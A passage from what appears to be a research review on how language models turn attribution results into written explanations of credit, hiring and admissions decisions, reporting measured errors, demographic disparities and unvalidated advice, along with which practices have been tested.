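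These errors affected women more than men. In the staff data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. Of the women, 53% had this much experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, the narratives gave the correct direction of the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

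Other differences came from the race label itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that race or gender had played no part in the decision. When the researchers changed only the stated race of the non-white applicants to white, the share fell to 10%. Because nothing else in the prompt changed, this small experiment shows that the label caused the difference. The disclaimers left less room for other features. Narratives with one mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for those without.

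GPT-4o mini mentioned health for 28% of students in poor health and 2% of the rest. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the random forest had not used health.

### From a description to advice

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, trained a small language model to approve or refuse US mortgage applications and to explain its decisions without SHAP values. For refusals, they prompt it to give the main reasons, followed by "specific, doable steps the applicant can take to improve their chances next time".

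Telling an applicant that her high debts lowered the model's estimate only describes the model, whereas telling her that paying them down will improve her chances predicts what will happen after she acts.

The prompt calls for predictions of this kind, but the training data can't support them. The data contain applications and the lenders' decisions, not what happened when an applicant followed advice and reapplied. Training rewarded the model for correct decisions, then for readable and polite explanations, but no reward depended on whether the steps worked.

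The researchers recruited 110 people online to compare the messages with those of the untrained model. Participants preferred the trained model's messages in 78% of 536 comparisons. On average, they rated its steps 4.1 out of 5 for being concrete and doable, compared with 3.4 for the untrained model, and rated its trustworthiness 4.1, compared with 3.7. Participants found the advice more convincing, but there is no evidence that it was more effective. The researchers acknowledge that an online panel can't replace a trial in live lending.

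A lender could at least change the application as the message suggests, rerun the model, and drop the advice if the decision stays the same.

### Which practices researchers have tested

The evidence is strongest for computing the reasons first and having the language model repeat them. Geng and colleagues got near-perfect results, but only for lists of feature names, without directions or full sentences. To check prose, Van den Bulck and colleagues used a second language model to extract every stated value, direction and rank, then compared these with the originals. They checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. A lender could use the same method to catch faulty letters before sending them.

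Withholding sex, race, age and health from the prompt removed most of the differences that came from those labels, but not the errors about direction. With this information withheld, only the two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups. No applicants read the narratives, so nobody knows how the errors or the disclaimers affect readers.

Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits next to it, but they did not test whether this helps. None of these studies tested a warning that the features may not be causes. Kaur and colleagues gave everyone a tutorial, so their results can't show whether people would have done worse without one.

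The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is also an untested proposal. Its ten items include the model's output, the reference group, the rule for hidden features, stability tests and known weaknesses. A worked example for a credit model lists 1,000 reference applicants and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It has no warning against reading the scores as causes, although the paper lists this among the common failures.

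The true sentences in the table of published claims need testing too, and the true-false-cannot-infer format would suit them. Researchers could randomly split a group of managers, telling half that "complaints drive churn" and the other half that "complaints raise this model's predicted risk". They could then ask all of them whether the company would lose fewer customers if it hid its complaints form.
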